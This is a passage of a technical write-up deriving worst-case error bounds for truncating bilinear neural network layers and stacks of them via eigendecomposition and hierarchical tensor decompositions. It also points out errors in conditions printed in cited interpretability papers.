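which Pearce and colleagues divide into an interaction part, a linear part and a constant. Most of their models have no biases, but one task benefited greatly from them. In that task the network had to decide whether an image was similar enough to a target, or to the target's negative, which requires a threshold. Without biases the model had to imitate the threshold with quadratic terms, and these generalised poorly.

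Appending a 1 to the input turns all three parts into one quadratic form. With x′ = (x, 1), the output along u is

x′ᵀQ′x′ = xᵀQx + 2q·x + q₀,

where Q′ consists of Q with q added as an extra row and column and q₀ in the corner. The eigendecomposition and truncation of Q′ work as before. But if x has length one, x′ has length √2, so the eigenvalue bound doubles to 2|λₖ₊₁|, where λₖ₊₁ now belongs to Q′. For an input of length r it is (r² + 1)|λₖ₊₁|.

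At r² = 512 the extra 1 is negligible, but the bound can still be very loose because it allows x′ to point in any direction. The last entry of x′ is always 1, however long x is. The worst input for the eigenvalue bound is a multiple of the discarded eigenvector, and this multiple usually has a last entry other than 1. The table shows three residuals, each with a largest eigenvalue magnitude of 0.05, where v is a unit vector.

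| Discarded part of the output | True worst case, r = 1 | Eigenvalue bound, r = 1 | True worst case, r² = 512 | Eigenvalue bound, r² = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05(v·x)² | 0.05 | 0.1 | 25.6 | 25.65 |
| 0.1(v·x) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.26 | 25.65 |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 25.65 |

For long inputs, the bound is nearly exact for a quadratic term, but about eleven times too large for the linear term and 513 times too large for the constant. These overestimates matter because, according to *Bilinear*, the dimension that holds the biases is often the most important one. The simplest remedy is to truncate only Q and keep the linear and constant terms in full, which takes d + 1 numbers, the same as one eigenvector with its eigenvalue. The error is then purely quadratic again, and the bound r²|λₖ₊₁|, where λₖ₊₁ is an eigenvalue of Q, is exact.

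For a truncation of Q′ itself, we can compute the exact worst case. The error has the form

e(x) = xᵀAx + 2a·x + a₀,

where A, a and a₀ are the blocks of the residual matrix, and the task is to maximise it over the ball ‖x‖ ≤ r. In optimisation this is known as a trust-region problem, after methods that trust a quadratic model of a function only within a certain distance of the current point. Although the function can curve upwards in some directions and downwards in others, there is a simple test for a global maximum. A point x of length r is one if some number μ ≥ 0, at least as large as every eigenvalue of A, satisfies

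(μI − A)x = a.

To see why, take any other point y in the ball. Substituting a = (μI − A)x into both errors gives

e(x) − e(y) = (x − y)ᵀ(μI − A)(x − y) + μ(r² − ‖y‖²),

and neither term on the right can be negative.

It remains to find μ. Let αᵢ be the eigenvalues of A, and aᵢ the components of a along its eigenvectors. The condition fixes each component of x as aᵢ/(μ − αᵢ), so x has length r when

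Σᵢ aᵢ²/(μ − αᵢ)² = r².

As μ rises above the largest αᵢ, the left side falls steadily towards zero, so a one-dimensional search finds the root. The maximum is then a₀ + μr² + a·x.

If a is orthogonal to the top eigenvector of A and the sum is still too small when μ equals the largest eigenvalue, we keep this μ and add enough of the top eigenvector to bring x to length r. If all the eigenvalues of A are negative, the maximum may lie inside the ball, where μ = 0. RMSNorm puts the inputs on a sphere, so this case doesn't arise and μ may be negative. Repeating the calculation for −e gives the largest error in the other direction.

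Take a layer with two inputs of total length at most one, and suppose that the error is 0.9x₁² + 0.5x₂² + 0.16x₁ + 0.6x₂. Here a = (0.08, 0.3), and the equation for μ is

(0.08/(μ − 0.9))² + (0.3/(μ − 0.5))² = 1.

Its solution above 0.9 is μ = 1, which gives x = (0.8, 0.6) and a largest error of 1.244. The eigenvalue bound is 1.82, about 46% larger.

The same method works for a ball around a particular input ξ, because substituting x = ξ + y only changes the linear and constant terms. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) examines whether any input within a given distance of a test point changes a classifier's decision. Its method for general polynomial networks requires solving a system of polynomial equations, and the upper limit on the number of complex solutions grows exponentially with the number of variables. The problem is much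 easier for a single bilinear layer, because the difference between two class scores is a quadratic function, and an eigendecomposition and a one-dimensional search are enough to find its lowest value in the ball.

### Error relative to the size of the output

An error of 25.6 may be negligible or overwhelming, depending on how large the output is. Doubling the length of the output direction u doubles every eigenvalue and every error without changing anything about the quality of the approximation. A natural way to remove this dependence is to divide the worst-case error by the largest output magnitude on the same sphere. For a layer without biases this gives

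r²|λₖ₊₁| / r²|λ₁| = |λₖ₊₁|/|λ₁|.

The ratio doesn't depend on the length of the input or of u, so it can be compared across layers and models. In the spectrum that Pearce and colleagues plot for the digit 5, the three eigenvalues of largest magnitude are about −0.18, −0.16 and 0.14. If we keep the first two, the ratio is 0.14/0.18, or about 0.78, so the error could be more than three quarters of the largest possible output.

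A small ratio still doesn't limit the relative error on a given input or determine how large the outputs are in practice. Suppose that d = 512, |λ₁| = 0.5 and |λₖ₊₁| = 0.05. The output can then reach 256 and the error 25.6, so the ratio is 10%. But if real inputs never have more than 5% of their squared length along v₁, the top eigenvector contributes at most 12.8, half the error that the bound permits.

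The ratio can also be large for a harmless reason. Adding 10 to all six eigenvalues in the running example adds 10 to the output on every input of length one. If the layer adds the same amount to every class score, the classifier's decisions don't change. But the ratio with two eigenvectors kept rises from 0.10 to 0.69, because those two eigenvectors now also have to approximate the added constant.

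For a classifier, it is more useful to compare the error with the margin between two classes than with the largest possible output. If u is the difference between the two output directions, the sign of the output determines which class scores higher. Whenever the truncated output is larger in magnitude than the worst-case error, the full layer ranks the two classes in the same order as the truncated layer.

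## Does the bound carry over to all the outputs of a layer at once?

It does, but in a weaker form. Suppose that a layer has 512 outputs and that truncation leaves each of them with a worst-case error of 0.05 on inputs of length one. The error of the whole output vector, measured by its length, then reaches at least 0.05 on some input and never exceeds 0.05 × √512 ≈ 1.13. Where the worst case falls in this range depends on whether the same inputs are bad for many outputs. Computing it exactly is intractable in general. (For inputs of length r, all these errors grow by a factor of r², as before.)

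### The worst case over all output directions

The layer has m outputs, and E⁽ᵃ⁾ is the residual matrix of output a. Stacking these matrices gives a third-order tensor of size m × d × d. On an input x, the error is a vector e(x) whose a-th entry is xᵀE⁽ᵃ⁾x.

The length of a vector equals its largest component along any unit vector u. Therefore

‖e(x)‖ = max over u of xᵀE(u)x, where E(u) = Σₐ uₐE⁽ᵃ⁾.

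E(u) is the residual matrix for the output direction u. If we also maximize over all unit vectors x, we get the largest operator norm of E(u) over all unit vectors u, which is the spectral norm of the residual tensor.

*Complexity and computation for the spectral norm and nuclear norm* (Hu, Jiang and Li, 2022) uses a slightly more general definition, which maximises √(Σₐ (yᵀE⁽ᵃ⁾z)²) over unit vectors y and z that may differ. For a bilinear layer the two definitions agree, because E(u) is symmetric and attains its operator norm with one eigenvector as both y and z.

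### Why the exact value is hard to compute

With one output, an eigendecomposition gives the worst case directly. With several, the best x and the best u depend on each other, and a pair that can't be improved by changing x or u alone may still be far from the overall maximum.

Hillar and Lim (2009) prove in *Most Tensor Problems are NP-Hard* that it is NP-hard to decide whether a given non-zero number is the spectral norm of a third-order tensor. A polynomial-time method for this problem would therefore solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. The problem is still NP-hard for symmetric tensors, which stay the same however we reorder their three indices. Every symmetric tensor belongs to some bilinear layer with equally many inputs and outputs, so the problem is also NP-hard for bilinear layers. It remains NP-hard when the truncation keeps k eigenvectors, because a layer can have k extra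 inputs with eigenvalues so large that the truncation keeps only those.

Very close approximation is also hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee a lower bound within a relative error of about 1/(2N²), where N is the size of the tensor's description. This result does not rule out coarser estimates.

Hillar and Lim also show that deciding whether some non-zero input makes every output of a layer zero is NP-hard. The difficulty comes from combining outputs. For a single output, such an input exists unless the output's eigenvalues are all positive or all negative, which is easy to check. Their proof encodes the problem of colouring a graph with three colours so that neighbouring vertices differ. A graph with four vertices becomes 35 quadratic polynomials in 35 unknowns, or equivalently a bilinear layer with 35 inputs and 35 outputs. The non-zero inputs that this layer sends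 to zero correspond to valid colourings.

The spectral norm is easier to compute for a layer with very few outputs. Hu and colleagues prove that it takes only polynomial time if the number of outputs is fixed. They describe the method from that proof as impractical, but they also give a usable one based on a grid of points on a sphere. For two outputs, we can try 100 evenly spaced directions u over half a circle and record the largest operator norm of E(u). Moving u by a distance δ changes this norm by at most δ times the spectral norm, and every direction on the half circle is within 0.016 of one we tried. The true maximum is therefore at most 1.6% above the largest value found. But the grid grows exponentially with the number of outputs, and Hu and colleagues' experiments stop at six outputs.

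### Bounds that can be computed

For hundreds of outputs, ordinary matrix computations still give upper bounds. The simplest is the square root of the sum of the squared per-output bounds, √(Σₐ ‖E⁽ᵃ⁾‖²). It requires only one discarded eigenvalue per output, but it allows for a single input being the worst one for every output.

Flattening the tensor into a matrix often gives a tighter bound. If we stack the residual matrices into one md × d matrix, its largest singular value is an upper bound. This value never exceeds the root of the summed squares, because multiplying the stack by x gives a vector of squared length Σₐ ‖E⁽ᵃ⁾x‖².

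We can also unroll each residual matrix into a row of d² entries and stack the rows into an m × d² matrix. The error vector is this matrix times the unrolled xxᵀ, which has length one, so the matrix's largest singular value is again an upper bound. The Frobenius norm of the tensor is the square root of the sum of the squared discarded eigenvalues across all outputs, and it is at least as large as each of the other bounds.

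In every row of the table, each output taken alone has a worst-case error of 0.5. The vectors v and w are perpendicular and have length one.

| Errors of the outputs | True worst case | Stacked | Unrolled | Root of summed squares | Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5(v·x)² twice | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.5(v·x)² and 0.5(w·x)² | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 0.5(x₁² − x₂²) and x₁x₂ | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 |
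| x₁x₂, x₁x₃, …, x₁x₅₁₂ | 0.5 | 11.3 | 0.71 | 11.3 | 16.0 |

In the last row, one input entry multiplies each of the others. Each output has a different worst input, and no input of length one can be close to all of these worst inputs. The unrolled bound is 41% too large here, while the stacked bound is too large by a factor of 23. But with a single output, the stacked bound is exact and the unrolled bound is just the Frobenius norm, so it makes sense to compute both and use the smaller.

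The error at any input is a lower bound on the worst-case error. Hu and colleagues take the worst input for each separate output and evaluate all the outputs there. A standard local search can improve on this by setting u to e(x)/‖e(x)‖, replacing x with the top eigenvector of E(u), and repeating. The error never decreases between steps, and the search ends with a specific bad input. The search may stop at a local maximum, but if the lower bound is close to the best upper bound, there is little need for the exact maximum.

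### Shared output directions

Decomposing each output separately gives each one its own best k squares, but it ignores anything the outputs have in common. For instance, if two outputs have the same interaction matrix, the method lists the same eigenvectors twice.

The higher-order singular value decomposition starts by finding shared output directions. In the version that Pearce and colleagues use, each interaction matrix becomes one row of an m × d² matrix. An ordinary singular value decomposition of that matrix gives orthonormal output directions u₁, u₂, …, ordered by their singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, where σᵢ is the Frobenius norm of the interaction matrix along uᵢ. We can then truncate twice, by keeping only the first s directions and k eigenvectors for each.

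On inputs of length one, dropping the later directions causes an error of at most σₛ₊₁, by the same argument as for the unrolled bound. Because the directions are at right angles, the errors combine by Pythagoras, and the total is at most

√(σₛ₊₁² + Σᵢ≤ₛ μᵢ²),

where μᵢ is the magnitude of the largest discarded eigenvalue for direction uᵢ.

Pearce and colleagues applied the method to their MNIST classifier. The leading direction separates digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a prominent horizontal line, mainly 5. The second direction splits digits by the orientation of their top stroke. One digit dominates some of the other directions, and the less important directions are harder to describe. They judged the result no easier to interpret than a separate decomposition for each digit, but expected the method to become more useful as the number of classes grows.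 With ten outputs there are at most ten shared directions, so sharing them gains little.

Sharing can also make a description longer. Suppose that two outputs are (v₁·x)² and (v₂·x)², where the unit vectors v₁ and v₂ have an inner product of 0.6. Described separately, each output needs one eigenvector. The shared directions are the sum and the difference of the two outputs, scaled to length one, and each needs two eigenvectors.

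Tarasov and colleagues warn that the higher-order method has to handle the full tensor, about 69 billion entries per layer at a width of 4,096. Finding the output directions doesn't require this. They are the eigenvectors of the m × m matrix whose entries are the inner products trace(Q⁽ᵃ⁾Q⁽ᵇ⁾) of the interaction matrices, and its eigenvalues are the σᵢ². This matrix equals DKDᵀ, where K has one row and one column per hidden neuron and

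Kₕ𝓰 = ½[(lₕ·l𝓰)(rₕ·r𝓰) + (lₕ·r𝓰)(rₕ·l𝓰)].

For the language model with 2,048 hidden neurons per layer, K has about 4 million entries, while the full tensor has 134 million.

### The classical guarantee

The full higher-order method compresses the inputs too. It projects x onto r shared input directions, the leading eigenvectors of Σₐ (Q⁽ᵃ⁾)², and describes the layer by how pairs of these directions act on the s shared output directions. A classical result bounds the squared Frobenius error by the sum of the squared singular values discarded from all three flattenings of the tensor, one for the outputs and one for each copy of the input. The two input flattenings of a bilinear layer have the same singular values, so the bound counts the discarded input terms twice.

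The proof removes the discarded parts one index at a time. If T is the tensor and P₁, P₂ and P₃ are the projections for its three indices, then

T − P₁P₂P₃T = (T − P₁T) + P₁(T − P₂T) + P₁P₂(T − P₃T).

The three terms are orthogonal, so the squared error is the sum of their squared norms. Projection never increases a norm, so each squared norm is at most the sum of the squared singular values discarded for that index. Any approximation with the same numbers of directions has a squared error at least as large as each of these three sums, so the higher-order method's error is at most √3 times the smallest possible.

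The bound can be tight. *A Parallelizable Quaternion Higher-Order Singular Value Decomposition with Applications* (2023) extends the guarantee to tensors of quaternions (a four-part generalisation of complex numbers) and gives a numerical example in which the squared error is 0.0171 and the bound is 0.0175. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to stacks of bilinear layers.

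An alternative is to look for a layer with fewer neurons that computes nearly the same outputs. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues point out that a layer's weights already give a CP decomposition of its tensor, which is a sum of simple terms, one per neuron. Shortening this sum is much harder than truncating a higher-order decomposition. In *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks*, Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel (2025) describe computing a CP decomposition as ill-posed and generally NP-hard, while approximation with shared directions is tractable and its error can be controlled. Tarasov and colleagues add that a best approximation with a given number of terms may not exist.

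### When output directions overlap

Interpretability researchers are often interested in output directions that, unlike those considered so far, are not at right angles to each other. Many come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sparse sum of feature directions. Pearce and colleagues' SAEs have four times as many features as the model has dimensions, or 2,048 features for a width of 512.

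Overlap between feature directions doesn't affect the bound for any one feature, since that bound holds for every output direction. But it does cause an error when we rebuild the output vector by multiplying each direction by the output's component along it and adding the results. For example, if the directions are u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and the output is y = (1, 0), the components are 1 and 0.6. The sum is then (1.36, 0.48) instead of (1, 0), because the part that the directions share is counted twice.

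Pearce and colleagues correct this by using a pseudo-inverse to rebuild the layer. If the directions are the columns of a matrix U and span the output space, the pseudo-inverse U⁺ satisfies UU⁺ = I. Each interaction matrix is then paired with a row of U⁺ instead of with the direction itself. In the example, the rows are (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), and 1 × (1, −0.75) + 0.6 × (0, 1.25) = (1, 0), which is the correct result.

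They also state that the inner product of direction j with row k of U⁺ is one if j = k and zero otherwise, so the rebuilt layer returns each interaction matrix unchanged. The inner products take these values only if the directions are linearly independent, which 2,048 directions in 512 dimensions cannot be. The rebuilt layer is still correct if the interaction matrices are exact, but it may not return truncated ones unchanged. For example, three unit vectors u₁, u₂ and u₃ in a plane at 120 degrees to one another sum to zero, so their interaction matrices do too. The truncated matrices usually don't, and then no layer has all three as its interaction matrices. The pseudo-inverse returns the layer whose interaction matrices are closest to them in total squared Frobenius error. Its error along u₁ mixes the errors of all three truncations, so the bound for u₁ alone no longer applies.

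Rebuilding can also amplify errors. The length of the rebuilt error vector is at most the square root of the sum of the squared errors along the features, divided by the smallest singular value of U. Pearce and colleagues found two features in their language model that point in nearly opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.975). If these were the only features in their plane, the smallest singular value would be 0.16, and the errors could grow by a factor of up to 6.3. A larger set of features need not have this problem. If 2,048 unit directions are spread evenly over 512 dimensions, the smallest singular value is 2, and equal errors along all of them give the same bound as errors of that size along 512 perpendicular directions.

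### How many numbers the description takes

In each layer of the small language model, L, R and D have 2,048 × 512 weights each, or 3,145,728 in total. An eigenvector and its eigenvalue take 513 numbers, so keeping k such pairs for each of the 512 outputs takes 262,656k numbers.

| Description | Numbers | Share of the layer's weights |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 interaction matrices in full | 67,239,936 | 2,138% |
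| 2 eigenvectors for each output | 525,312 | 17% |
| 12 eigenvectors for each output | 3,151,872 | 100% |
| 3 eigenvectors for each of 2,048 SAE features | 3,151,872 | 100% |
| 100 shared output directions, 10 eigenvectors each | 564,200 | 18% |
| 100 shared output and 100 shared input directions | 607,400 | 19% |

With twelve eigenvectors per output, the truncated description is slightly larger than the layer it approximates. When the outputs are SAE features, three eigenvectors per output are enough to make it larger, even without counting the features themselves. A short list of eigenvectors for each output is therefore not necessarily a short description of the layer, though it can still describe a single output well.

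The layer's own weights are a compact representation because the outputs share them. Each hidden neuron has 1,536 weights and contributes a positive and a negative square to all 512 outputs, while an eigenvector in a separate list contributes to only one. The outputs are also far from independent. According to a formula that Borsoi and colleagues give, almost every 512 × 512 × 512 tensor needs at least 87,496 CP terms, but the layer has only 2,048.

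In a layer with few outputs, by contrast, the truncated eigendecompositions can take fewer numbers to store than the weights. The image classifier in Pearce and colleagues' workshop paper has 300 inputs to its bilinear layer, 300 hidden neurons and ten classes, for a total of 183,000 weights including the output matrix. Ten eigenvectors per class, with their eigenvalues, take 30,100 numbers, about a sixth of that.

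A short description of a wide layer has to use shared directions, and its accuracy depends on how quickly the σᵢ fall. The spectra of the separate outputs don't determine that rate. For example, if each of the 512 outputs is the square of a different input entry, every interaction matrix has a single non-zero eigenvalue, but all the σᵢ are equal, so no output direction can be dropped with less error than any other.

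## Can a stack of bilinear layers be truncated under one bound?

A stack of bilinear layers can be truncated under one bound as long as nothing between the layers rescales each input separately. A stack of L layers computes a polynomial of degree up to 2^L, and a single tolerance ε can limit the total change in its coefficients. The resulting bound on the outputs is much weaker because it grows with the 2^L-th power of the input's norm.

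A simpler approach is to truncate each layer on its own and follow the errors upwards. Suppose that the first layer outputs y and its truncation outputs y′. Write f(p, q) for the vector with entries pᵀQ⁽ᵃ⁾q, where the Q⁽ᵃ⁾ are the interaction matrices of the second layer. Then

f(y, y) − f(y′, y′) = f(y − y′, y + y′),

so the second layer multiplies the error y − y′ by at most S‖y + y′‖, where S is the spectral norm of its tensor.

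This bound is valid, but it can be very loose, and truncating layers separately can discard the wrong directions. Take a first layer with outputs y₁ = x₁² and y₂ = 0.1x₂², and a second layer that computes

z = y₁² + 400y₂² = x₁⁴ + 4x₂⁴.

The output y₂ holds only 1% of the first layer's squared Frobenius norm, so a truncation based on this layer alone drops it. This reduces z from 4 to 0 on the input (0, 1), where z was at its largest for inputs of length one. The layer-by-layer bound on the error is 400 × 0.1 × 2 = 80, which is 20 times the actual error of 4.

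### From a stack to a tree

The χ-net of Dooms and colleagues avoids this problem by representing the whole stack as one tensor. The network consists of a linear embedding, bilinear layers and a linear unembedding. The layers have no output matrix D, because the next layer's L and R can absorb it.

Each layer is quadratic in its input, so each output of a two-layer network is a weighted sum of products of four input entries. The coefficients of these products form a tensor with four input indices and one output index. With L layers, the tensor has 2^L input indices. For a three-layer classifier with ten classes, whose input is a 32 × 32 greyscale image with a constant appended, the full tensor has about 10²⁵ entries.

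This tensor unfolds into a tree of small tensors, so it never has to be written out in full. The last layer sits near the root and takes two copies of the layer below as input, each of which takes two copies of the next layer down, and so on to 2^L copies of the embedding. All copies of a layer share the same weights. A connection between two tensors in the tree is called a bond. The tree has one bond below the unembedding, two below the last layer, four below the layer before that, and so on to 2^L directly above the embeddings. The total is 2^(L+1) − 1, or 15 for three layers.

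Without a constant input, every term of the polynomial would have degree exactly 2^L. Dooms and colleagues append a 1 to the input to allow terms of all lower degrees. They also need a normalisation that keeps the network polynomial, which RMSNorm doesn't, because it divides by a length that depends on the input. They use a variant of batch normalisation that divides by an average length, and after training they multiply this fixed scaling factor into the neighbouring weights. The guarantee below therefore doesn't cover a transformer with RMSNorm before each bilinear layer.

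On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, χ-nets with one to four layers reached 83.8%, 84.2%, 85.4% and 86.5% accuracy. Ordinary ReLU networks of the same depths scored 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points higher, while a linear model reached only 23%.

### Orthogonalise, diagonalise, truncate

The algorithm starts from layers whose interaction matrices are already symmetric. It makes one pass up the network and one pass down, then truncates every bond.

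The upward pass removes differences of scale between layers. It flattens a layer of width h into a matrix with one row per output and h² columns, then factors that matrix as RQ, where Q has orthonormal rows. Q replaces the layer, and R moves into the layer above. That layer uses its input twice, so each of its interaction matrices F becomes RᵀFR. The pass starts at the embedding and ends at the unembedding, which is multiplied by the last R. Everything below the unembedding then preserves Frobenius norms, so the norm of the whole tensor equals the norm of the new unembedding.

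In the example, R has diagonal entries 1 and 0.1. Moving it upwards changes the second layer's coefficients from 1 and 400 to 1 and 4, which now reflect how much each direction contributes to the final output.

The downward pass finds the important directions at each bond. In principle, we could flatten the whole tensor into a matrix M with one row for each dimension of the bond, and compute its singular values. The Gram matrix G = MMᵀ has the same information in an h × h matrix. At the top bond, G is UᵀU, where U is the unembedding. Suppose that G has eigenvalues g₁, g₂, … at some bond, and let F₁, F₂, … be the interaction matrices of the layer below it along the matching eigenvectors. The Gram matrix one bond further down is then

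Σⱼ gⱼFⱼ².

A direction at the lower bond therefore matters to the extent that important directions at the upper bond depend on it. All copies of a bond have the same Gram matrix, so the algorithm needs only one eigendecomposition per layer.

At each bond, truncation keeps the r eigenvectors of G with the largest eigenvalues. These eigenvectors form the columns of a matrix V. The layer below then outputs only its r components along them, and each interaction matrix F in the layer above shrinks to VᵀFV. In the example, the Gram matrices at the two lower levels both have eigenvalues 1 and 16. Keeping one direction at each bond leaves 4x₂⁴, the larger of the two terms, whereas the layer-by-layer method would have kept x₁⁴.

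The whole computation takes O(L·h⁴) operations. Factoring an h × h² matrix takes about h⁴, as does multiplying a layer by a matrix, while an eigendecomposition takes only about h³. Dooms and colleagues say that memory is the tighter limit in practice, because each layer must be written out as h³ numbers. At their width of 256, that is about 17 million numbers.

Working with Gram matrices also makes small singular values less accurate, because squaring them brings them closer to the rounding error. In single precision, singular values below roughly 0.03% of the largest are unreliable. This hardly matters at a tolerance of 10%, but it does for very accurate truncations.

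### The guarantee

The error bound comes from the hierarchical singular value decomposition. *Hierarchical Singular Value Decomposition of Tensors* (Grasedyck, 2009) developed this decomposition for tensors stored as trees. Ivan Oseledets and Eugene Tyrtyshnikov published closely related work the same year.

Let T be the full tensor and m = 2^(L+1) − 1 the number of bonds. Cutting one bond applies an orthogonal projection P to T. Number the projections from the root to the leaves, so that the truncated tensor is T′ = Pₘ⋯P₁T. The order matters, because projections at bonds on the same branch need not commute. Now split off the last projection:

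‖T − Pₘ⋯P₁T‖² = ‖T − PₘT‖² + ‖Pₘ(T − Pₘ₋₁⋯P₁T)‖² ≤ ‖T − PₘT‖² + ‖T − Pₘ₋₁⋯P₁T‖².

The first step is Pythagoras, since Pₘ projects the second part into a space orthogonal to the first. The second step holds because projections never increase a norm. Repeating the argument for the remaining projections gives

‖T − T′‖² ≤ Σⱼ ‖T − PⱼT‖².

Each term on the right is the sum of the squared singular values discarded at one bond. If each term is at most ε²‖T‖²/(2^(L+1) − 1), the terms add up to at most ε²‖T‖², so the relative Frobenius error is at most ε.

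*Multilevel Adaptive-Rank Methods for Linear and Nonlinear Systems* (2026) uses the same rule for general tensors with d indices. At each node, the square root of the discarded sum must stay below the permitted error divided by √(2d − 3). For a χ-net, which has d = 2^L + 1 indices, 2d − 3 is the number of bonds.

The permitted share shrinks quickly with depth. The table assumes ε = 0.1. Its last column is the factor by which an appended constant increases the output bound on inputs of length one, as derived below.

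| Layers | Degree | Bonds | Share each bond may discard | Distance from the best truncation, at most | Factor from the constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.33% | 1.7× | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 0.14% | 2.6× | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | 15 | 0.07% | 3.9× | 16 |
| 4 | 16 | 31 | 0.03% | 5.6× | 256 |
| 6 | 64 | 127 | 0.008% | 11.3× | 4.3 billion |

The fifth column follows from a result in *An Introduction to Hierarchical (H-) Rank and TT-Rank of Tensors with Examples* (Grasedyck and Hackbusch, 2011). For any such tree, the error is at most √(2d − 3) times the smallest error possible with the same bond sizes. For one layer, this factor is √3, the same as for the higher-order singular value decomposition.

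Other tree shapes have a smaller factor. *Tensor completion in hierarchical tensor representations* (2014) gives √(d − 1) for a tensor train, in which the indices are attached along a single chain. For nine indices, this factor is 2.8 instead of 3.9. But a train may require wider bonds for the same tensor. Grasedyck and Hackbusch construct a tensor with six indices whose bonds all have width two in a balanced tree, while every possible train requires a bond of width four.

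The bonds don't have to share the tolerance equally. If δ₁, …, δ₄ are the sums discarded at one bond of each level in a three-layer network, from the embedding upwards, the bound on the squared error is

8δ₁ + 4δ₂ + 2δ₃ + δ₄.

Discarding a given amount just above the embedding therefore uses eight times as much of the error budget as discarding the same amount just below the unembedding. If each level gets a quarter of the budget, then at ε = 0.1 we can discard 0.25% at the top bond and 0.03% at each bottom bond.

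The sum can overestimate the error because it can include the same loss more than once. In the two-layer example, truncation removes the term x₁⁴, which has norm one. This loss appears at six of the seven bonds, so the bound is √6 ≈ 2.4, although the error is 1.

A direct calculation avoids the overestimate. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues compute the inner product of two stacked networks with a few matrix multiplications per layer, without writing out any full tensor. Since

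‖T − T′‖² = ‖T‖² − 2⟨T, T′⟩ + ‖T′‖²,

three such inner products give the exact Frobenius error after truncation. Their printed formula for bilinear layers omits a factor of ½ per layer. The omission cancels in any ratio, including the relative error, but it makes the squared norm of a three-layer network 128 times too large.

### The printed condition

Dooms and colleagues state the condition for each bond in terms of the Gram matrix G and its truncation G′:

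‖G‖_F² − ‖G′‖_F² ≤ ε²/(2^(L+1) − 1) · ‖G‖_F².

This doesn't guarantee a relative error of ε. As *Distributed Hierarchical SVD in the Hierarchical Tucker Format* (2017) notes for the corresponding matrix in its own algorithm, the singular values are the square roots of the eigenvalues. The squared Frobenius norm of G therefore adds up fourth powers of singular values, while the proof needs their squares. The sum of the squares is the trace, so the correct condition is

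tr G − tr G′ ≤ ε²/(2^(L+1) − 1) · tr G.

Another advantage of the trace is that it equals ‖T‖² at every bond. The error in the printed condition probably arose because the paper describes the eigenvalues of G as singular values. The condition would be correct if they were.

A single layer with one output is enough to show the difference. Suppose its interaction matrix has eigenvalues 1, 0.2 and 0.2, and we keep only the first. There are three bonds, so at ε = 0.1 each may discard 0.33%. The discarded eigenvalues contribute 0.32% of the sum of fourth powers, which satisfies the printed condition. But they contribute 7.4% of the sum of squares, and the relative error is 27%, above the 10% limit.

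The printed condition is never stricter than the correct one, because raising singular values to a higher power shifts weight towards the large ones that truncation keeps. The gap widens with the number of small singular values. In a three-layer network of width 256, a bond might have one singular value of 1 and 255 of 0.04. The printed condition would allow us to discard all 255 small values at ε = 0.1, even though the relative error would be at least 54%.

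### From coefficients to outputs

Write x̃ = (1, x) for the input with its constant. The output is T applied to 2^L copies of x̃, and the tensor product of these copies has length ‖x̃‖^(2^L). By Cauchy–Schwarz, the error of the output vector is at most

‖T − T′‖_F · ‖x̃‖^(2^L) ≤ ε‖T‖_F · ‖x̃‖^(2^L).

Appending the constant to an input of length one gives a vector of length √2, which multiplies the bound for three layers by (√2)⁸ = 16. If the input has length 10, the factor is (√101)⁸ = 101⁴, or about 104 million.

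The simplest way to meet a required output accuracy is to work backwards from it. To keep the output of a three-layer network within 0.5 of the original on inputs of length one, ‖T − T′‖_F must be at most 0.5/16 ≈ 0.031. This holds if, at each bond, the square root of the sum of the squared discarded singular values is at most 0.031/√15 ≈ 0.008.

This absolute tolerance is safer than a relative one, because a small relative error in the tensor can correspond to a large change in the function. Suppose one output is 10 + q(x), where the coefficients of q have Frobenius norm one and the constant 10 has its own entry in the tensor. Dropping q gives a relative error of 1/√101, just under 10%, but the truncated output no longer depends on the input.

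The same can happen without a constant. The tensor of the function x₁⁸ + x₂⁸ + … + x₂₅₆⁸ has Frobenius norm 16, and the function's largest value on inputs of length one is 1. Dropping one of the 256 terms causes a relative Frobenius error of only 6%, but on the unit input along the dropped coordinate, the output falls from 1 to 0.

Dooms and colleagues leave a bound on the loss to future work, but a crude one follows from the output bound. A classifier's usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the softmax assigns to the correct class. Its gradient with respect to the class scores is the vector of predicted probabilities minus a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, which has length at most √2. Truncation therefore changes the loss on any input by at most √2 times the length of the output error. This loss bound is usually far too loose to be useful because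 the output bound contains a factor of millions. A practical guarantee would need a better way to handle the input's length.

### The sharp bound

The exact worst case is the largest value of the error polynomial on inputs of a given length. For one layer and one output, this was the operator norm of the residual matrix. The analogue for a stack is the spectral norm of the residual tensor, which is the largest value the tensor takes when each input index can take a different unit vector. A network puts the same vector into every input index. Stefan Banach proved in 1938 that this restriction doesn't change the maximum if the tensor is symmetric in its input indices.

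For one output of a stack of L layers without constants, the sharp error bound for inputs of length r is r^(2^L) times the spectral norm of the fully symmetrised residual tensor. With several outputs, we also take the maximum over output directions. With an appended constant, replacing r with ‖x̃‖ still gives an upper bound, but it may not be sharp because the first entry of x̃ is always 1.

Symmetrising each layer isn't enough for Banach's theorem to apply. For example, networks A and B can both compute x₁²x₂². Network A squares each input in its first layer and multiplies the squares in its second, while network B multiplies the inputs in its first layer and squares the product in its second.

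| Tensor for x₁²x₂² | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm | Largest output, r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Network B | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Fully symmetrised | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Every layer in both networks has symmetric interaction matrices, but the spectral norm of A's tensor is twice the largest output. The two tensors have no non-zero entries in common, so their difference has a larger Frobenius norm than either of them, even though the networks compute the same function. A truncation can therefore have a large Frobenius error in the tree without changing the outputs.

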